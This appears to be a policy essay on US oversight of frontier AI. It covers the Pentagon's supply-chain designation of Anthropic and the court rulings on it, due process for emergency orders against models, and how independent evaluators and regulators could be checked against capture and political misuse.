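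By the same reasoning, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. People don't debate a model's trillions of parameters one at a time, so the weights are more like object code, which only a machine reads.

They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers. The building's appearance is expressive, but the First Amendment doesn't protect its lift shafts and fire exits from regulation. They acknowledge the objection that a skyscraper's structure can be separate from what it expresses, while a language model's function is to produce expression.

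The objection has some force, but it supports protecting what the model writes more than the file of numbers that produces it. Courts have also upheld limits on plainly expressive code when the government was concerned with what the code did. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld a judge's ban on publishing a DVD-unlocking program online. The court accepted that the program was speech, but treated the ban as aimed at the program's ability to break copy protection. A court could take a similar view of a model that breaks into computers.

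Outputs have a better claim to protection. Mark and Scher argue that a person who writes a political leaflet with a chatbot is still speaking, just as a company speaks when it pays for a campaign advertisement. The Supreme Court has also recognized readers' rights, protecting Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda even though its authors had no First Amendment rights. The law professor Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024).

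The disagreement matters most when a model acts with little supervision. Someone who asks for a leaflet and edits the result has clearly expressed a view, but a person who tells an agent to make money and later discovers that it has published a thousand articles has a weaker claim to be their author. Mark and Scher see no precedent for giving a model speech rights of its own.

### How the Pentagon designated Anthropic

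The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. Anthropic let the military use Claude on condition that it did not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline at a meeting on 24 February, telling it to agree by 5 pm on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it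 is essential to it.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company. He also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic and added, "This decision is final."

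The paperwork came afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, completed a four-page memo on the risks. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March.

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10, which dates from a 2011 law, protects national-security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a wider range of government technology purchases.

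| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add harmful functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add harmful functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, plus a finding of urgency if the agency acts before hearing the company |
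| Company's reply | The statute provides for none | 30 days before the decision, or afterwards if the case is urgent |
| Result in court | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Section 3252 relies on checks inside the government instead of a hearing. The Secretary must consult procurement officials and explain to congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that didn't discuss milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead.

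Under section 4713, the agency normally tells the company about the recommendation against it and shares the basis as far as security allows. If the agency finds an urgent national-security interest, as Hegseth did, it can decide first and complete these steps as soon as practicable.

The letter notifying Anthropic of its designation under section 3252 stated the legal conclusions and allowed 30 days to appeal. The designation took effect immediately, and the company learned its factual basis only after suing.

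### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It challenged the section 3252 designation in California. It had to challenge the other designation, made under the 2018 Act, in the D.C. Circuit, because the Act requires challenges to be filed there within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising the government, which violates the First Amendment. The protected speech was Anthropic's own, so this finding did not depend on whether Claude's outputs are speech.

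Lin then applied *Mathews*. Damage to reputation alone is not enough to require due process, but Anthropic had also lost the right to compete for federal work and stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue. The risk of a mistake was high because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version before using it.

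The government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon controlled when it installed new versions, so it had time to hear the company first. She also found it inconsistent that Michael had called Anthropic "hostile" on 2 March, then emailed the company on 4 March to say they were "very close" to a deal.

The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Lin set aside the designation and approved a permanent injunction, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

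In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected to the ruling on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer agreed that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to deny the original supplier a chance to reply.

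Anthropic fared worse in the Washington case. In April three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision, and Anthropic filed a second challenge as a precaution (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

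On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as "manipulating" it, even without a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) points out that under this reading an ordinary software company might qualify because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", limited the law to deceptive or subversive acts.

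The majority held that a hearing after the decision was enough. The Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion, given its reasons, and let the company contest both, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges accepted that the matter was urgent, partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

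The statutes differ enough that both courts could be right about what each statute covers. Their views on due process are much harder to reconcile, because both concern the same company and the same few days. Lin's view is more persuasive on urgency. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so it could probably have allowed a week of that time for a reply. The majority's best answer is that military planners needed to start replacing Claude at once, and that a new contract or system built on Claude would have made the change harder.

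The majority also thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference, a conclusion that The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes from Anthropic's petition for a rehearing. Pentagon officials had Anthropic's reply when they made their June decision and did not change their minds, which supports the majority's view. But Hegseth had publicly called the decision final before the formal process began, so his refusal to reverse it months later is poor evidence of how an uncommitted official would have decided.

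Another panel of the D.C. Circuit had been less willing to make this assumption when it ruled on 18 August on the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a Chinese technology company, as a "Chinese military company". Lin quotes the panel as saying that judges "cannot presume" that a chance to respond before the final decision would have had no effect. The panel required the government to give advance notice, share the unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply, unless it showed a particular need for haste. It sent the decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling the listing.

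On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse thinks this one probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

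For now, Anthropic has won against one designation but remains subject to the other, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the section 4713 restrictions as active.

### When the hearing can come later

The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 it upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy poultry that inspectors considered rotten, since the owner could sue for damages afterwards. Courts also let the government freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because the group could otherwise move it.

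*Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a US Supreme Court case about a racehorse trainer, is a closer parallel to the suspension of an AI model. New York suspended the trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing because the test gave it good grounds. But it held that the state had violated due process because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, and Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on his case.

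In 1988 the Court allowed regulators who had suspended a bank president to take much longer, up to 90 days from his request for a hearing to a decision. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so the regulators were not relying only on their own suspicions.

These cases suggest that the FRONTIER Act's provisional order would probably satisfy due process if an outside evaluator had confirmed the danger. An order that relied on an untested claim would be more vulnerable to challenge, because the developer might wait up to 40 days for the Secretary's decision. The June letter to Anthropic looks weaker than both because it had no end date and the company had no right to a prompt hearing.

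### Using secret evidence

Classified evidence makes a fair hearing harder, but it rarely makes one impossible. The simplest solution is an unclassified summary. In criminal trials, judges can approve a summary in place of a classified document if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to prepare a defence.

A summary has to be specific to be useful. An engineer can't check a statement like "A reliable source has bypassed the model's safeguards." The developer needs to know which version the source tested, what the model did and whether officials tried the same request on rival models. It usually doesn't need to know who the source was, because it can often reproduce the problem once it knows what to test.

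If a summary would reveal too much, a lawyer with a security clearance can read the evidence. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have read secret files this way, in a secure room and without discussing them with their clients. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have considered either a summary or a cleared lawyer before relying on secret evidence against Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon. The court let the charity's designation stand because it thought neither would have changed the result.

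A lawyer alone may miss a technical mistake, so AI cases would also need engineers with security clearances. Some developers already employ them. Because the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, it could probably have shown some of the company's staff any classified evidence about their own product. This proved unnecessary because the government filed the entire record of the section 3252 designation on the court's public docket.

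As a last resort, a judge can review the evidence without showing it to the company or its lawyers. The D.C. Circuit has accepted this in cases about terrorist designations. This protects sources well and lets the judge check that some evidence exists, but the company has no chance to point out errors. For example, a judge who read only Michael's memo might well have believed that Anthropic could switch off Claude during a battle.

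An independent technical expert with a security clearance would reduce this problem. The court that approves intelligence wiretaps can already appoint outside advisers, including technical ones, and Congress could give judges in AI cases the same power.

### Four procedures compared

The table scores four procedures on the protection they offer the company. A 2 means a firm guarantee, even with an exception for emergencies, a 1 means a partial or discretionary guarantee, and a 0 means none. The June directive is the letter that suspended Fable and Mythos. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

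| Procedure | Notice | Reasons | Hearing | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip licence | 2: warning of a refusal, then 20 days to reply | 1: specific reasons only as far as security and foreign policy allow | 1: written reply, with an oral hearing only if the Under Secretary agrees | 1: 90 days, with many pauses |
| June 2026 directive | 0: immediate effect | 1: a legal ground but no supporting facts | 0: no right to one | 0: "until further notice" |
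| EU correction order | 2: at least 10 working days to respond, unless urgent | 2: exact grounds in writing | 1: usually in writing only | 1: prompt review after urgent action, but no fixed date |
| FRONTIER Act order | 2: notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless urgent | 2: written findings with facts | 2: access to all the evidence, though the Secretary decides | 2: lapses after 45 days, or 90 for a final order, unless renewed |

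## Checks on regulators and on the evaluators they rely on

A fair hearing does little good if the decision rests on wrong test results. Government agencies often lack the staff to test frontier models themselves, so recent American proposals rely on private evaluators, whom developers usually choose and pay. Officials then have to supervise the evaluators, and someone else has to oversee those officials.

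### Licensing evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private evaluator with a federal licence. This would apply to companies that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, which is probably only a handful. Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly compliance audit, which checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. An IVO would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

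A testing company that wanted a licence would apply to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its application would include a plan describing its tests, how it would keep the tests current, how it would recommend and check fixes, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

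An IVO would apply an unusual standard, under which a developer's precautions must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Engineers can measure whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but weighing that against better medical advice is largely a political judgement. Two honest evaluators could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model should pass. A lenient evaluator could pass almost any model by assuming large benefits.

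The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write them. The rules must require IVOs to disclose their sources of funding and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. For compliance auditors, the bill itself bans fees that depend on the audit's result and bars the auditor and the party it audits from having a financial interest in each other. The bill doesn't apply these bans to IVOs, though the regulations could. The developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it, since the bill provides no other source of money.

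At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes to the final version before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether they were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The IVO could not stop a release itself, but if it discovered that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this.

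The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, let its methods become obsolete, or misdescribed its plan or departed from it in a way that materially impaired its work. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would give evaluators good reason to put their doubts in writing, and perhaps to recommend more fixes than necessary.

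Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO for careless work. They would need clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small testing company could hardly get insurance against a billion-dollar disaster. But the immunity removes one of the usual penalties for a bad audit, so the threat of losing the licence has to be the main deterrent.

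### Registries and the September accord

Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and let developers pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft set no common licensing standards for evaluators, as *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* reports. Officials would therefore know who the evaluators were but would have little basis for rejecting one they considered incompetent or too friendly to developers.

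The company has since promised proposals to stop developers from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, its federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino, also wrote that states should keep an important role in setting evaluators' standards. Charlie Bullock, quoted in Zvi's earlier post, thought the draft already gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did, though he saw possible conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

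Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two California laws on AI auditors that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, nobody may sell an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law without registering with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. The state can remove auditors from the registry for breaking the rules. Evaluators can also seek a voluntary state designation, which requires them to demonstrate expertise in AI risk.

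Neither law requires a company to get an audit, although a court may treat one as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from a model. That could reward companies for getting easy audits as well as rigorous ones. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, but California's registry mainly regulates auditors, so parts of it might survive.

The White House chose voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump signed a one-page accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers:

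- technical controls on models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor

The accord sets up no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company picks its own auditor, and the companies will meet to write the standards.

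The accord also set no dates. In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter that month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls.

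The companies will also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they may start work a month before a company has written the standards they are supposed to check. Still, outsiders can now at least notice if a company misses a date.

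### What happens when companies pay their own examiners

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The two-year experiment randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

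Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories responded by polluting less.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution but had a reason not to report it under the old one. Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, nobody can tell which mattered most. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

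Other research suggests that familiarity and competition can make the problem worse. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, examined nearly 17,000 factory inspections and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them and when the same auditor had been there before. The FRONTIER Act would have one IVO assess a developer continuously and would not require rotation. That would help the evaluator understand the company, but the two could become too comfortable with each other.

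Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than a regulator could rewrite a statute. That is plausible if evaluators compete on accuracy, but they may compete on leniency instead. Victor Bennett and colleagues' *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), a study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests, found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. AI developers could also leave evaluators that failed them, unless the regulator chose their evaluators or restricted switching.

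### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was sending it false readings.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing do much of the certification itself, through employees who acted on the agency's behalf. The FAA used to appoint such employees and deal with them directly, but under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them. They could approve about a third of the MAX's certification plans at first, and 79 of 91 by late 2016. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's certification unit, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45.

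A House committee's 2020 report on the crashes cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA also lacked important facts. Boeing made the software more powerful during development and later admitted in a criminal settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about this change.

The Boeing case is more useful as a warning about understaffing than as a direct forecast for IVOs, because an outside evaluator should be more independent than Boeing's own employees were. If Commerce has a few dozen people to read long technical reports from several IVOs, it may accept whatever they conclude.

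In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and set penalties for managers who pressure them. It is hard to judge whether this worked. A panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in January 2024, but the cause was bolts left out at the factory, not a flaw in a design that Boeing's staff had approved.

The case also offers some support for the accord's board committees. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors, partly because no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety. Directors who regularly receive an auditor's warnings will find it harder to claim that they didn't know.

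### Which remedies would help with AI

Measurements of factory smoke are easy to check because a second technician can repeat them. Evaluations of AI models involve more judgement, so two competent teams may disagree. Auditing company accounts also requires judgement, and evidence from that field suggests that checking evaluators can still work. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, but some countries refused to let it inspect firms on their territory. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors and found that those the board could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might fail.

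The FRONTIER Act would partly provide such a check. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But the bill sets no minimum number of these assessments and doesn't require that a different evaluator carry them out.

Some invented figures show why the number matters. Suppose a developer pays an IVO $10 million a year, and a critical report creates a 20% chance that the developer will leave. Being strict then costs the IVO an average of $2 million. Suppose also that the IVO's licence is worth $60 million, and that Commerce will revoke the licence if it discovers the IVO was lenient.

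- If only a disaster would expose the leniency, and the chance of one is 1%, being lenient costs an average of $0.6 million.
- If Commerce also repeats one assessment in ten and detects leniency half the time, the chance of exposure rises to about 6% and the average cost to $3.6 million.

The IVO makes more money by being lenient in the first case and by being strict in the second. The real figures are unknown, but catastrophes are rare, so the threat of losing its licence only after one is a weak deterrent.

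Random assignment would remove the $2 million penalty for strictness. Commerce could collect fees from the largest developers, pay the IVOs itself and randomly assign each developer an IVO qualified to test its kind of model. Developers would object that an evaluator unfamiliar with their systems would waste months, and that more outsiders would see their secrets. Keeping each IVO with the same developer for two or three years would answer most of the first objection.

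### Whether the agencies can do the checking

All of these remedies need capable officials, and the two Commerce offices most involved are short of them. In *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* (2022), Gregory Allen, Emily Benson and William Reinsch found that the budget for BIS's core work had barely grown since 2010 after inflation, while its workload had grown much larger. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald reported in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That officer could not have inspected many data centres. The backlog of 2025 and the empty offices behind two names in Nvidia's applications suggest that the problem persists.

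CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, is in a weaker position. No statute guarantees its existence. In the spring of 2026 its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, left within days of starting, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Chris Fall took over, but by November the centre again had no permanent head. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the centre's $10 million budget would pay for about 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

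Higher salaries and a permanent legal basis would help CAISI more than another reporting requirement would, because an agency that cannot reproduce an evaluator's tests has to trust the results, whatever its legal powers.

### Inspectors, auditors and statistics

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, who can examine internal records and report problems to the agency's head and Congress. An inspector general can find out how officials made a decision but cannot reverse it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general, for example, investigated the commission's decision to let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running.

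The President can dismiss inspectors general, but the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without this notice. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued. An inspector general can therefore investigate a careless licensing office fairly safely, but takes a much bigger risk investigating a decision the President ordered.

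The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and is safer from such pressure. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. The FRONTIER Act would require the GAO to report every year on whether IVOs are really independent and whether there are enough of them. The bill does not require it to examine how the Secretary uses emergency orders, though a congressional committee could request that review. The GAO cannot enforce its recommendations. By its own count, agencies carry out roughly 70% of them within four years, and AI can change a lot in that time.

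Published statistics are a cheaper check on regulators, but they have to include the right categories. BIS's annual figures for Congress show that in the early 2020s it handled around 40,000 applications a year and approved about 85%. It formally refused only 1–2% and returned most of the others without a decision. Anyone who looked only at refusals would think that BIS almost never turns an exporter away. Processing times are also misleading if they leave out days when the official clock is paused.

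Statistics are much less useful for detecting bias in decisions about frontier models. An analyst with 40,000 applications could test whether officials favour large exporters over small ones, but when there are only six leading developers, one company's long delay could reflect bias, a dangerous model or bad luck. Written reasons for each decision would be more useful.

### Conflicts of interest and expiry dates

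Federal officials commit a crime if they take part in a particular matter that affects their own finances, those of a spouse, or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. To avoid this, they can sell the investment that creates the conflict, recuse themselves or obtain a waiver. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, still had at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. The White House had granted him waivers, and Sacks denied any conflict. Publishing waivers lets outsiders judge such an arrangement, although the official still holds the investments.

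Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they handled personally, and senior officials may not lobby their old department for a year after leaving. These rules still allow former officials to advise a chipmaker behind the scenes as soon as they leave. Longer bans would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they would also discourage AI engineers, whom the government already struggles to hire, from spending two years at CAISI.

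When a power has an expiry date, Congress has to reconsider whether to keep it. The FRONTIER Act would put an expiry date on the Secretary's emergency orders but not on the power to issue them.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. A determined executive can avoid them, as presidents did after the old export-control statute expired in 2001, using emergency powers to keep its rules in force until Congress replaced it in 2018. A single senator can also use an expiry date to end a programme with broad support. In July 2023 a federal programme that inspected dangerous chemical plants for security weaknesses lapsed because Senator Rand Paul blocked its renewal. A five-year limit with an expedited vote in both chambers would reduce the risk of one senator blocking a renewal.

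### Capture and political use

People who distrust these agencies fear both that industry will capture them and that officials will use safety powers to punish a company the President dislikes.

Both fears are reasonable. Nvidia's general counsel helped officials with the conditions for the company's own chip sales. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). But a court found that the administration had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. Both fears can apply to the same company within a week. Six days after Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos in June, the White House and Anthropic were reportedly drafting a joint framework for assessing risk, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald (2026).

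Critics on both sides have reason to worry about the vice chairs of the task force behind the accord. One, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm with large AI investments. Another, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon memo against Anthropic.

| Check | Against capture | Against political use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment of evaluators | Strong: a developer cannot pick a lenient one | Strong: officials cannot pick a hostile one |
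| Repeat testing | Strong | Moderate: it can expose a false alarm if officials do not control the tester |
| Recusal and job restrictions | Moderate | Weak: a loyal official may have no money at stake |
| Inspectors general | Moderate | Weak while the President can dismiss them |
| GAO audits | Moderate, but slow | Moderate, but slow |
| Published statistics | Moderate for chips | Weak for models, because there are so few developers |
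| Expiry dates | Weak: companies can lobby for a lapse | Moderate: officials must justify the power again |

Some safeguards against capture by industry increase the risk of political misuse, and vice versa. Giving the Secretary more discretion helps an honest official resist a powerful company, but it also helps a vindictive official target one. Letting developers choose their evaluators protects them from a hostile government but weakens the tests. Capture is probably the more common danger in routine work, since companies deal with the same officials every week and the public rarely pays attention. Political misuse is more likely in an emergency, when one person can act quickly with little evidence.

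Random assignment is the best of these checks because it limits both sides, but it covers only the evaluators. The most useful additional check on officials would be a public log of their contacts with companies about pending decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act already requires agencies to put improper private communications on the record, but only in formal cases. A log would have recorded the January call between Nvidia's lawyer and officials, and shown whether Amazon's chief executive contacted the White House before Anthropic lost its models. Officials could delay publishing an entry for a few months if it would reveal a security investigation.
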